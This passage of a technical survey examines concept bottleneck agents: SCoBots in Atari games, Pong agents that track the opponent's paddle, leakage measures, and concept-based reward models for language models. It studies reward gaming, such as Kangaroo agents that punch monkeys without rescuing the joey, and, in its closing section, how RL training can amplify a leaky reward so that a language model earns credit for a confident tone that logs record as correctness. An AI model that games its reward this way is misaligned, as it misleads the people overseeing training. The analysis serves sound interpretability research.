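$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames of the game, $s_t$, into a list of objects, $\Omega_t$. Each entry gives the object's class, current and previous positions, size, colour and, where available, orientation. The relation extractor $\mu$ uses fixed formulas to calculate relations, $\Gamma_t$, such as distances and speeds, from this list. The action selector $\rho$ uses these relations to choose the action, $a_t$. A person can remove any object, property, relation or action from the chain. Delfosse and colleagues call this pruning.

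The action selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO. People can't easily read such a network, so an algorithm called VIPER then trains a decision tree to imitate it. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each comparing one number with a threshold. VIPER fits a new tree to the network's behaviour rather than converting the network itself, though Delfosse and colleagues cite a proof that networks of this kind can be rewritten exactly as trees. The tree therefore shows exactly how it chooses its own actions, but it explains the network's actions only where the two agree.

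In Skiing, the player must steer between pairs of flags. Suppose the skier is 60 pixels from the left edge of the screen and the left flag is 80 pixels from that edge. The object extractor supplies both positions, and the relation extractor subtracts them to get a horizontal distance of +20. In the published example, the tree chooses "right" because this distance is greater than 15.

A tree given only the two positions would need many tests to approximate the difference between them. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents got worse in six of nine games. Agents that kept the neural network got noticeably worse only in Seaquest, because a network can compute distances from the positions.

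### Scores in nine games

The researchers trained SCoBots on nine Atari games, along with convolutional agents, which learn directly from the game's pictures. Each agent trained for 20 million frames, and the scores are averages over three training runs. For the "guided" SCoBots, people pruned the concepts and, in some games, added extra rewards.

| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Convolutional agent | Human |
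|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least as well as the convolutional agents in every game. This is roughly true of the unguided version, but the guided version did clearly worse in Boxing.

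The convolutional agents were also a weak baseline. The same researchers' convolutional agents scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo with an older version of the games and different training settings. The newer version is harder because it randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, but longer training can overcome that. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained a picture-based PPO agent with the same random repeats for 200 million frames, and it scored 13,525 in Kangaroo. SCoBots also received object positions that the convolutional agents had to work out from pictures. The results show that a policy restricted to readable concepts can play these games competently, but they are weak evidence of how much the restriction lowers scores after full training.

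### Watching the wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read the tree of an unguided SCoBot and found that the agent chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with the height of its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The researchers let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle every tenth frame. The two heights had a correlation of 99.6%, so an agent that lines up with the enemy is usually close to the ball's height too. The researchers suggest that the enemy's paddle may also have been the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen. This explanation is less convincing for SCoBots, which did not get their positions from the picture.

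The agent used the distance between the paddles as a substitute for the position of the ball. Leakage did not cause this, because the distance concept measured exactly what its name described. The leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues would be zero here, since the concept values contain nothing beyond the true concepts. An agent can still act for a bad reason when its bottleneck has no leakage, but the bottleneck makes that reason visible.

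Delfosse and colleagues tested their reading of the tree by hiding the enemy's paddle while the enemy kept playing. Unguided SCoBots and convolutional agents both fell to about the level of random play. Agents trained with DQN, an older method for learning games from pictures, failed in a similar way. Their failure was surprising because importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect an agent's choice, had marked the ball and both paddles. Someone could easily conclude from those maps that the agent was following the ball and trying to hit it past the enemy.

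An importance map shows where the relevant information is, but not how the agent uses it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked this kind of attention throughout training in custom versions of Pong. Agents focused first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on their own. That sequence could come from an agent that uses the opponent as a cue for the ball or from one that studies the opponent to beat it. The SCoBot's tree was more specific because it contained the comparison between the two paddles.

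Hiding the enemy is an imperfect test because it also puts the agent in a situation that never occurred in training. A second, more precise test keeps the enemy visible but freezes it after it returns the ball. This breaks the link between the two just when the agent has to return the ball.

### Two ways to repair the Pong agent

Delfosse and colleagues removed the enemy from the list of objects, and the resulting SCoBots scored 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for unguided SCoBots. They could also play when the enemy was hidden. This second result almost follows from the first, because an agent that never receives the enemy's position gets the same kind of input whether or not the enemy is hidden. The first result is more informative because it shows that an agent can win without seeing its opponent, by returning the ball at angles that are hard for the enemy to reach.

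The researchers also tried an extra reward for keeping the paddle near the ball. They added it because points are rare early in training, when a random agent needs about 2,230 steps to score one. With the extra reward, a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. The researchers report that agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy either. Pruning was therefore not the only repair, but in both cases reading the tree would show a person what needed fixing.

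The tree shows which concepts lead to an action, but people have to infer the agent's goal. If a tree for CoinRun tested the distance to the end of the level and never the distance to the coin, that would be strong evidence that the agent had learned the wrong goal. In Pong, someone had to realise that the enemy's paddle was a poor thing to follow and then find out why following it worked.

### Kangaroo and Skiing

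In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. The game also gives points for punching monkeys, and an agent can score more by staying on the bottom floor and punching them than by climbing. An agent that does this is following its reward correctly, but the reward doesn't match the game's purpose.

Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving in the right direction along each platform and for climbing. With this reward, guided SCoBots completed the level every time, while unguided SCoBots and convolutional agents did not complete it. A decision from an unguided agent's tree shows the punching habit, but anyone watching the agent play would probably have noticed it too.

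The bottleneck made the new reward easy to write because the program already had the kangaroo's position. But the researchers could have given the same reward to a convolutional agent, since they needed the position only to calculate the reward during training. They did not report trying this. They also pruned the guided agent's concepts and actions, so the result doesn't separate the effect of pruning from the effect of the reward.

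Skiing has a different problem. The agent loses points for time at every step, but the game scores the flags only at the end of the run, so it is hard for the agent to learn which earlier moves mattered. Unguided SCoBots and convolutional agents had identical average scores and spreads between runs, which suggests that they failed in the same way. Both did worse than random play, which scores −17,098.

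The first extra reward for Skiing depended on the horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. The researchers then added a reward for downhill speed, and the guided agents averaged −6,530. They describe this as reaching human scores, although it is about 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

The sensible decision at 15 pixels from the flag came from a guided agent. People had rewarded that agent for its position relative to the flags, so its tree unsurprisingly tests the distance to a flag. In both games, the agent's score or behaviour was enough to show that something was wrong, and the extra reward probably did most to correct it. Pong is better evidence for the value of reading concepts, because the agent scored well and its play looked normal.

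### Concepts taken from the game's memory

SCoBots used OCAtari, a program that reads the positions of objects from the game's memory, instead of learning to recognise objects, and calculated the relations with fixed formulas. The reward could therefore change only the action selector, so this design blocks the main route for leakage. It also means that the study does not test whether a bottleneck stays readable when the agent has to learn its concepts.

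Even the object positions that OCAtari reads from the game's memory are sometimes wrong. *PoE-World* (2025), a study of world models made from small programs, describes fixing errors in OCAtari's object detection and in the boxes it draws around objects in Pong.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable detector by making it miss objects 5% of the time and adding random errors to each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but the test used the neural-network version of the agents, not the decision trees. The errors were also random, so they could not leak useful information, whereas the errors of a detector trained together with the policy might.

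The guided agents also depended on people knowing what to remove. For Pong, the researchers removed the enemy, all colours and several relations. Pruning also cut the average training time of SCoBots from 12.5 hours to 7.6. For Seaquest, the researchers kept no relations, and the guided agent scored more than twice as much as the unguided one. That is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, in which Seaquest was the only game where neural-network agents needed relations. People may not always know in advance which concepts will help.

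Some games need concepts that SCoBots don't have. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, but a list of objects and distances doesn't show which paths are open. Delfosse and colleagues leave mazes and similar layouts to future work.

### Did the Pong result hold?

The altered versions of Pong come from *HackAtari* (2024), a tool that started with 50 variations on 16 Atari games. By 2025 it had more than 200 variations. Many of them make a game easier, so a drop in score on those suggests that the agent had learned the wrong cue or strategy rather than that the task was harder.

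Blüml and colleagues used it to test six kinds of picture-based agent, which had only played ordinary Pong, on the version where the enemy stops moving. PPO fell from 18 points to −15, DQN fell from 19 to −15, and three other methods fell to between −13 and −18. IMPALA, a method with a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6. The failure in Pong therefore held for most agents, even with ten times as much training as in the SCoBots study.

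A similar failure occurred in Kangaroo. With the monkeys and falling coconuts switched off, the PPO agent could have walked safely to the joey, but its score fell from 13,525 to 0. An agent that had learned to rescue the joey should have found this version easier, so the result supports the earlier diagnosis without using any concepts.

After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, about 130 people also each played one of 15 games and then an altered version of it. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Across a larger set of variations, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in score of all the agents, at 20%. Their scores fell by less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people played. But SCoBots and the other object-based agents still scored much lower in most games where the rules or the behaviour of objects had changed. A readable policy can therefore still depend on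 the wrong things until someone reads and changes it.

Earlier in 2025, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* that the Pong agent can be fixed without a concept bottleneck. They removed the background from the images, either kept the objects or replaced them with simple shapes, and trained convolutional agents on the result. For comparison, they trained one agent on the original images and another on a list of object properties.

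| Input to the agent | Ordinary Pong | Enemy stops moving | Enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects without background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White boxes for objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes coloured by class | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer for each class | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent with the list did worst, even though its input included the ball's position. Like the unguided SCoBot, it shows that giving an agent named objects does not ensure that it uses the right ones. The agents that saw masked pictures did much better, although some of their scores varied widely when the enemy stopped moving. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks give more weight to information from nearby parts of a picture, so once the background is gone, they rely on the ball as it approaches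 the paddle.

These results contradict the claim that Pong agents need symbolic concepts to avoid the shortcut. Masking does not replace a concept bottleneck for diagnosing the shortcut, because a convolutional agent trained on masked pictures is still hard to interpret. The masks also failed to protect agents from many changes in other games, such as changes to the traffic in Freeway.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested relations between objects more directly. They compared agents given each object's position on the screen with agents given its position relative to one chosen object, usually the player. Across ten altered games, an agent with a simple network lost 62% of its score with screen positions and 7% with relative ones. For a transformer, which compares all the objects with one another, the losses were 30% and 4%.

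Pong with a hidden enemy was one of those ten games, but the averages do not show whether the agents stopped relying on the enemy. The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so an agent could fail completely in Pong and still have a small average loss. An agent trained on ordinary pictures lost only 7% by this measure. Relative positions wouldn't remove the shortcut anyway, because they still include the distance between the two paddles.

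The choice of relation also matters. In a simulated game of tag, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per test when Derstroff and colleagues gave it positions relative to the player, but only 1.4 times when they gave it positions relative to a fixed landmark.

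## Does leakage behave differently when decisions come in sequence?

SCoBots had little chance to leak, because a program read their concepts from the game's memory. An agent that learns its concepts can leak in all the ways a classifier can. It may also remember things it saw earlier, its actions affect what it sees next, and a rare mistake has many chances to occur in one episode. These are good reasons to expect leakage to matter more in policies than in classifiers, but there is little evidence. One direct test found a slight effect, and most of the other relevant experiments had a different purpose.

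### Two rooms that need opposite actions

Suppose a delivery robot must leave the storeroom by the left exit and the office by the right exit, and visits both rooms equally often. Its only concept is "light on", which is true in both rooms. A policy that has no memory and receives only the concept's true yes-or-no value gets the same input in each room. If it goes left with probability $p$, it chooses the correct exit with probability $p$ in the storeroom and $1-p$ in the office, which averages to one half for any $p$.

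Now suppose $g$ outputs 0.51 for "light on" in the storeroom and 0.49 in the office. A policy that reads these soft values can go left above 0.50 and right below it, and it will always choose correctly. Rounding would not stop this leak, because 0.51 becomes "yes" and 0.49 becomes "no". The "no" is wrong, but the policy can still use it to identify the office. If the values were 0.92 and 0.91, both would round to "yes" and the robot would again choose correctly half the time.

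The problem starts when a missing concept makes different states look alike. Experiments have shown this first step clearly, as in the tag game, where the strict model did far worse without angles and distances.

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) reports a more extreme case. He took agents that could already play the video game Breakout and sorted their internal features into 64 clusters. He then trained new policies that received only the number of the current cluster. One agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes this to a cluster mixing frames that looked similar but needed opposite moves, because the ball was travelling in different directions. The original agents had played well using the same features, so the features must have held the necessary information in some form, and the clustering discarded it. The new policies could not recover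 it because they had hard concepts, no memory and no side channel.

### What reward does to a concept value

Joint training gives a policy a way to fill such a gap. Leaving aside PPO's limits on the size of each update, the reward loss pushes a soft concept value $\hat{c}_t$ in the direction

$$A_t\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat{c}_t)}{\partial \hat{c}_t}$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $A_t$, the advantage, measures how much better the result was than the critic expected. When the robot happens to go left in the storeroom, the advantage is positive, and the update moves the storeroom's value towards whatever makes "left" more likely. In the office, successful moves to the right push the value the other way. The concept loss pulls both values back towards 1. A tiny accidental difference can therefore grow until the two forces balance, at a point that depends on $\lambda$.

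Researchers have demonstrated this effect in classifiers, but the case for it in policies still rests mainly on argument. LICORICE prevents it by freezing $g$, though any accidental difference already in $g$ remains.

Reward could also act indirectly even when $g$ is frozen, because the policy collects the states for the next round of labelling. LICORICE selects states for labelling where its five concept models disagree. If all five make the same mistake about a state, that state is unlikely to get a label, and $f$ can keep relying on the mistake. No published result shows whether this happens often.

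### Memory, residuals and the critic

Of the possible routes around the concepts, a residual has the best evidence. Adding one to a short list of concepts roughly doubled the win rate in the smaller tag games, but the experiment doesn't show whether the residual also duplicated the named concepts.

The effect of memory on leakage depends on where the memory is placed in the model. Zabounidis and colleagues put it before the concept layer, so a concept value at step 50 could contain information about anything the agent saw in the first 49 steps. Suppose only the corridor to the office has a carpet. A robot with this kind of memory could remember seeing the carpet and encode that by outputting 0.91 instead of 0.92 for "light on".

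Memory placed after the concept layer would be easier to follow. If "carpet" is on the concept list and the memory reads only concept values, the robot can still choose the right exit, and a person can see why from a log of those values. All the models in the tag experiments had memory before the concept layer, so the results don't show how much that memory contributed. The concept layer in Balloch's world model also reads a part of the agent's internal state that carries information from earlier steps.

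The critic is a less obvious route for leakage, because training it could alter the concepts if it shares layers with $g$, as it does in LICORICE. Ye and colleagues define $g$ as the whole path from picture to concepts and say that they freeze it, but their appendix also uses $g$ for the last layer alone. If they froze only that layer, the critic's loss could still change the image features below it, and therefore the concepts. Freezing the image features too, or giving the critic its own copy of them, would prevent this.

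An agent could even use its surroundings as memory. A robot that has only accurate hard concepts, including "carpet" and "near the wall", could learn to move towards the wall whenever it is on carpet and to stay there as it enters the office, but to enter the storeroom down the middle. The policy would then be using "near the wall" to mean "in the office". Every concept value would still be true, so a leakage score would be zero. This is a theoretical possibility that the main studies of concept policies did not test for. The Pong agent similarly used the enemy's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, but the robot would create the link itself.

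### A 1% error, two hundred times

Suppose a policy relies on a leaked trace, and correcting its concepts makes it choose a wrong action 1% of the time. A test of single decisions would show 99% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in an episode of 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

If one wrong action ends an episode in failure, only 13% of episodes succeed. A leak that looks negligible in a classifier could therefore determine the outcome of most episodes.

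The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent of each other. An average error rate of 1% means an average of two errors per episode. Those errors could be spread so evenly that every episode has at least one, or one episode in a hundred could go wrong at every step while the rest have none.

Research on imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert, has examined how such errors compound. Suppose an episode has $T$ steps and can lose at most one point per step. Suppose also that the learner makes a mistake with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step in the states the expert visits. After its first mistake, it may be in a state the expert never visited, where nothing is known about its accuracy. In the worst case it loses every remaining point, so

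$$\text{expected loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

The limit grows with the square of the episode's length. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 200$, it is 201 points, which is more than the episode contains, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee is much better if the error rate holds in the states that the *learner* visits and the agent can recover from mistakes. If each mistake reduces the total score by at most $u$ points, the expected loss is at most $u\epsilon T$, which is 6 points for $u = 3$. DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) aims for a low error rate in these states by having the expert label states that the learner has reached. LICORICE similarly labels concepts in states that the current policy visits.

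These limits apply only loosely to concept policies. The "expert" would have to be a policy that reads the true concepts, and a mistake would be a wrong action. A wrong concept does not always cause a wrong action. In DoorKey, about 5% of LICORICE's concept values were wrong. If errors were independent across the twelve concepts, about 46% of states would contain at least one wrong value. The agent still earned 99% of the reference reward, so either most of those errors must have been harmless or $f$ had learned to compensate for them.

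### Giving a policy the true concepts

Researchers can test a policy for leakage the same way they test a classifier, by replacing its estimated concepts with true ones. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) explains that this removes any extra information in the estimated values.

Grupen ran this test on jointly trained policies in Clean Up, another Melting Pot game. At every step, he replaced all of each agent's concept estimates with the true values from the game. Across 100 test episodes for each of five training runs, the average reward fell very slightly. He concluded that some leakage may exist but that the agents mostly encode the true concepts. That is reasonable, although the small drop could instead have occurred because the policies had learned from graded estimates rather than exact values.

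In a different experiment, using the cooking game, Grupen found that changing an agent's estimate of its teammate's orientation badly damaged the team's performance. He tested whether unfamiliar inputs were responsible by inserting the average estimate that the agent itself produced for its teammate's most common orientation. Performance fell in the same way, so the agents depended on that concept.

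New agents trained without the orientation concept relied mainly on "has soup" instead. This could be a real change of strategy, or it could be leakage, if the values for "has soup" had started to carry information about orientation. Fitting a classifier to predict orientation from those values would help to distinguish the two.

Zabounidis and colleagues also corrected all the concepts at every step. In simulation, the strict model's win rate rose from 83% to 84% with two defenders, from 74% to 80% with three and from 78% to 86% with five. None of these gains was statistically significant, unlike the much larger gain on the real robots. These results are evidence against heavy leakage, because a policy that depended on extra information in its concept values should have won less often when the corrections removed it. A small leak is still possible, because corrections also remove ordinary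 mistakes, and the improvement from that could hide a small drop in win rate.

On the robots, the model with a residual won 2 of 20 games without corrections and none with them. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest that the move from simulation to reality distorted the information in the residual, which nobody could correct by hand. The difference of two games is too small to test that explanation.

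### When only some concepts are corrected

The same researchers tried correcting only some of the strict model's concepts in games with two defenders.

| Concepts corrected | Win rate in simulation | Win rate on robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 25% |
| All five kinds | 84% | 95% |
| Range, strategy and target | 84% | 20% |
| All except strategy | 81% | 60% |
| Angle and distance | 78% | 80% |

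In simulation, correcting only angles and distances gave a win rate five points lower than correcting nothing. This is weak evidence of leakage, because each win rate comes from 200 games, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

Even a reliable drop would not prove leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, point out that correcting one concept while leaving a related one alone can create a combination of concept values that was absent from $f$'s training data. They argue that this can happen even when the list of concepts is complete. In the tag game, someone might correct "attacker within range" to "yes" while the distance estimate still puts the attacker far away.

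The researchers measured the problem in classifiers for photographs of birds. Each model had a side channel and 50 of the dataset's 312 concepts. Some were also trained to do well once all their concepts were correct, the remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the researchers, had proposed earlier. These models did slightly better on average with every concept corrected than with no corrections. But when the researchers corrected concepts one at a time in random orders, in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. The worst drop in performance was small on average.

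Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty that applies whenever one more correction increases the task loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed close to 78%. In a policy, the penalty would be harder to compute, because the effect of a correction on return may appear only many steps later.

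Corrections can also harm a policy for a reason that doesn't apply to a classifier. Correcting one concept for an x-ray leaves the image unchanged, so a plain bottleneck's other estimates stay the same. In a game, a correction can change the action and therefore the next state, where $g$ may estimate concepts less accurately. Zabounidis and colleagues report an effect of this kind: correcting range and target but not strategy made the model's estimates of strategy less accurate. They use this to help explain why the policy won 12 of 20 robot games when they corrected everything except strategy, but 16 when they corrected only angles and distances. That difference could also be chance, but the mechanism is plausible and does not require leakage.

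### Repairing concepts that researchers have damaged

Ye and colleagues tested interventions on LICORICE policies by corrupting the concepts and then correcting them. In PixelCartPole, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each concept. In three games with categorical concepts, they changed each value at random with a probability of 20%. Reward fell sharply. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the concept whose correction had helped most on its own, and reward rose with the number of corrections.

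This shows that $f$ uses the concepts and that a person can repair them, but it provides little evidence about leakage. Random noise carries no hidden information about the state, so removing it cannot destroy any. A leakage test would compare the policy's own estimates, without added noise, with the true values. LICORICE's estimates were already accurate in most of the games, so the two would differ little there.

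### The most used concept in Go

Pravetz's main experiment used Go on a 7×7 board. As in Breakout, he sorted a trained agent's features into 64 clusters and trained a new policy that received only the cluster number. For the agent trained with PPO, the new policy won 99.1% of games against the Go program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

To test whether the clusters controlled the policy's moves, Pravetz took 500 board positions and replaced the cluster number in each with five alternatives in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. This confirms that the policy responds to its concepts, but the design almost guaranteed that result because the cluster number is the network's only input. The move can stay the same only if two clusters lead to the same choice.

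He also replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever a particular cluster was active. The most common cluster, C47, was active in 33.0% of positions, and disabling it lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Disabling C16, which was active in only 15.4%, lowered it to 51.8%. A concept's frequency is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and an audit that checks only the most common concepts could miss more important ones.

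Neither experiment measures leakage, because the clusters have no stated meaning to compare their contents with. If someone named C16 "defend the corner", one could check whether all its positions fit that name. The answer might not carry over to another run, because when Pravetz repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the assignments agreed only partly.

The rules of the game also seem to create a side channel. One agent put every board it encountered into a single cluster, and its policy still won 98% of games. A network with one constant input can only produce one fixed ranking of moves. But a player can't put a stone on an occupied point, so the list of legal moves presumably determined which move from the ranking the policy played. That list depends on the board and bypasses the concepts. A high win rate against GnuGo on this small board is therefore weak evidence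 that the concepts contain a strategy.

### Measuring leakage over time

Grupen's test measures lost reward, which is only an indirect sign of how much information leaked. Information scores such as Parisini and colleagues' CTL score were developed for classifiers, and nobody seems to have applied them to a policy. Doing so would require a substitute for the task label.

The agent's own action is an imperfect substitute, because it also reflects ordinary concept errors. If $g$ misreads a light at random, the action may change even though the error contains no useful information. A better choice is the action $a^*_t$ that a strong agent without a bottleneck would take in the same state. The leakage at step $t$ could then be

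$$I(a^*_t;\, \hat{c}_t \mid c_t)$$

which is the number of bits that the estimated concepts add about the right action for someone who already knows the true ones. In the two rooms, this is 1 bit. If several actions are equally good, the strong agent's choice is partly arbitrary, and it would be better to predict which actions lead to a high return.

Memory calls for a second version, which also takes the earlier true concepts into account:

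$$I(a^*_t;\, \hat{c}_t \mid c_1, \dots, c_t)$$

Suppose "carpet" is on the list and the robot crosses the carpet only on its way to the office. The first measure still gives 1 bit, but the second gives 0, because a reader with the full history could work out the right exit. If nothing on the list ever distinguishes the two routes, both measures give 1 bit. A high score on the first measure and a low score on the second would suggest that a concept value carries information about listed concepts from earlier steps. High scores on both would mean that it holds information that no listed concept covers.

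Researchers could estimate both quantities with pairs of classifiers, as Makonnen and colleagues did for static data. They would have to put each episode entirely in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring states are so similar that a classifier could otherwise do well by recognising the episode.

The score of Debole and colleagues needs a different change, since it starts with the concepts that matter least to the task. In DoorKey, the key's position matters only until the agent picks up the key. The concepts would need a separate order for each stage of the game, because an average over the whole episode could hide a leak that occurs only after the pickup.

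*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as accuracy above the best that true concepts allow, and the same idea works for return:

$$\Lambda_J = \max\big(0,\; J(\pi) - J^*_c\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's average return and $J^*_c$ is the best return available to a policy that reads only the true concepts. The concept-only policy must have the same access to past concepts as a human reader would, or ordinary memory would count as leakage. The best such policy is difficult to find, but the return of a well-trained one approximates $J^*_c$.

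Ye and colleagues already trained such policies as their reference. Boxing is the most informative case because the reference agent's score left room for improvement. On average, LICORICE matched that score but did not exceed it, so there is no sign that leakage raised the return. This comparison would not detect a leak that only makes up for wrong concept values.

Shuffling the estimates could separate leakage from ordinary errors. At each step, a researcher would replace the agent's full set of concept estimates with a set that $g$ produced in another state with the same true concepts. The policy would still receive familiar combinations and the usual rate of mistakes, but the estimates would no longer carry information about the current state beyond its true concepts. In the two-room example, the robot would be right only half the time. A fall in return would show that the policy had been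 using that extra information.

DoorKey would be an easy place to start because its concepts have few possible values, so exact matches should be common. The Pong agent that scored well with mostly wrong concept values would reveal more, though the researcher would have to accept near matches. For agents with memory, shuffling single steps would make the estimates jump unnaturally, so it would be better to swap longer stretches of play in which the true concepts change in the same way.

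## What happens when a language model behind a bottleneck is trained by reward?

Most developers of chatbots and language agents finish training with reinforcement learning. The language model is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. In chat, the reward usually comes from a second network, the reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the better answer a higher score. If $r(x, y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$ is modelled as

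$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

A concept bottleneck could go into either the text generator or the reward model. Researchers have built reward models with named concepts. But neither Sun and colleagues nor Guide Labs trained their text generators by reward, so claims about what reward would do to the concepts in such a model still rest mostly on argument.

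### Scoring an answer through ten concepts

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, an early reward model of this kind. ArmoRM scores each answer on 19 named objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a second network sets the weight of each objective.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for repeating concepts, for uneven labels and for not testing the concepts individually. Their own concept bottleneck reward model has ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The reward is a weighted sum:

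$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

One network estimates the concept values $c_k$ from the prompt and the answer. Another sets the weights $w_k$ from the prompt alone, so safety can count for more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. Because the weights don't depend on the answer, two answers to the same prompt can score differently only if their concept values differ. A reader can see that verbosity lowered an answer's score, but not why the network gave verbosity that weight.

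The model learns from comparisons, such as which of two answers is more honest. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 64,000 prompts, so labelling one pair of answers per prompt on every concept would take about 640,000 labels. Laguna and colleagues used GPT-4o as the annotator and let the program choose which labels to request. The best rule was expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p_\theta(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[p_\theta(s)]\big]$$

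Here $s$ is the missing label, $H$ is entropy, and the averages run over plausible versions $\theta$ of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain zero or negative.) If one version gives a 90% chance that the first answer is more honest and another gives 10%, their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the gain from the label is 0.53 bits. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero because they agree.

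Concept accuracy rose faster with this rule than with random choice. The paper gives 320 as the number of samples acquired, apparently per round, and the training buffer holds up to 32,000, so the total number acquired is unclear.

Preference accuracy was about the same whichever rule chose the labels. This is odd because Laguna and colleagues built the preference labels as a weighted sum of the same ten concepts, so a model with more accurate concepts should predict preferences better. They attribute the unstable preference results to noisy feedback. Leakage is another possible explanation. They trained the model jointly on concepts and preferences, so the concept values may have encoded preference information before they accurately represented the concepts they were named for. Two of the researchers helped develop Makonnen and colleagues' leakage measure, but the paper reports no leakage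 score.

Building the preferences from the concepts also makes the list complete by design, which it would not be for real preferences.

### Comparison with an ordinary reward model

Laguna and colleagues did not compare their model with an ordinary reward model. The closest comparison is in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). Their model, SARM, passes a language model's hidden state through a sparse autoencoder and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the active features. The larger SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answer comparisons. Skywork, an ordinary reward model built on a language model of similar origin, scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5.

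The 5-point gap between ArmoRM and Skywork may not come entirely from the use of named concepts, because the two models were also trained on different data. SARM's result shows that a sparse layer need not lower accuracy. But SARM learned its features without names and GPT-4o labelled them after training, so the score doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if its concepts were named before training.

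### What a leaky reward teaches

One of SARM's features, labeled "Ethical considerations", has a positive weight. The texts that activate it include a warning about asking for sensitive information by email and the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." SARM reads its features at the last token, where a closing phrase has the most direct effect. A language model trained on this reward might therefore earn slightly more for ending its answers politely, and the log would list the gain under "Ethical considerations".

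Reinforcement learning can greatly enlarge such a leak. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers have the same true value on all ten concepts and the original model is equally likely to write either. The reward model's value for "correctness" also rises with a confident tone, which adds 0.2 to the reward of one answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely to write that answer as the other. Tone is not one of the ten concepts, so a log of the training run would record the change as an improvement in correctness.

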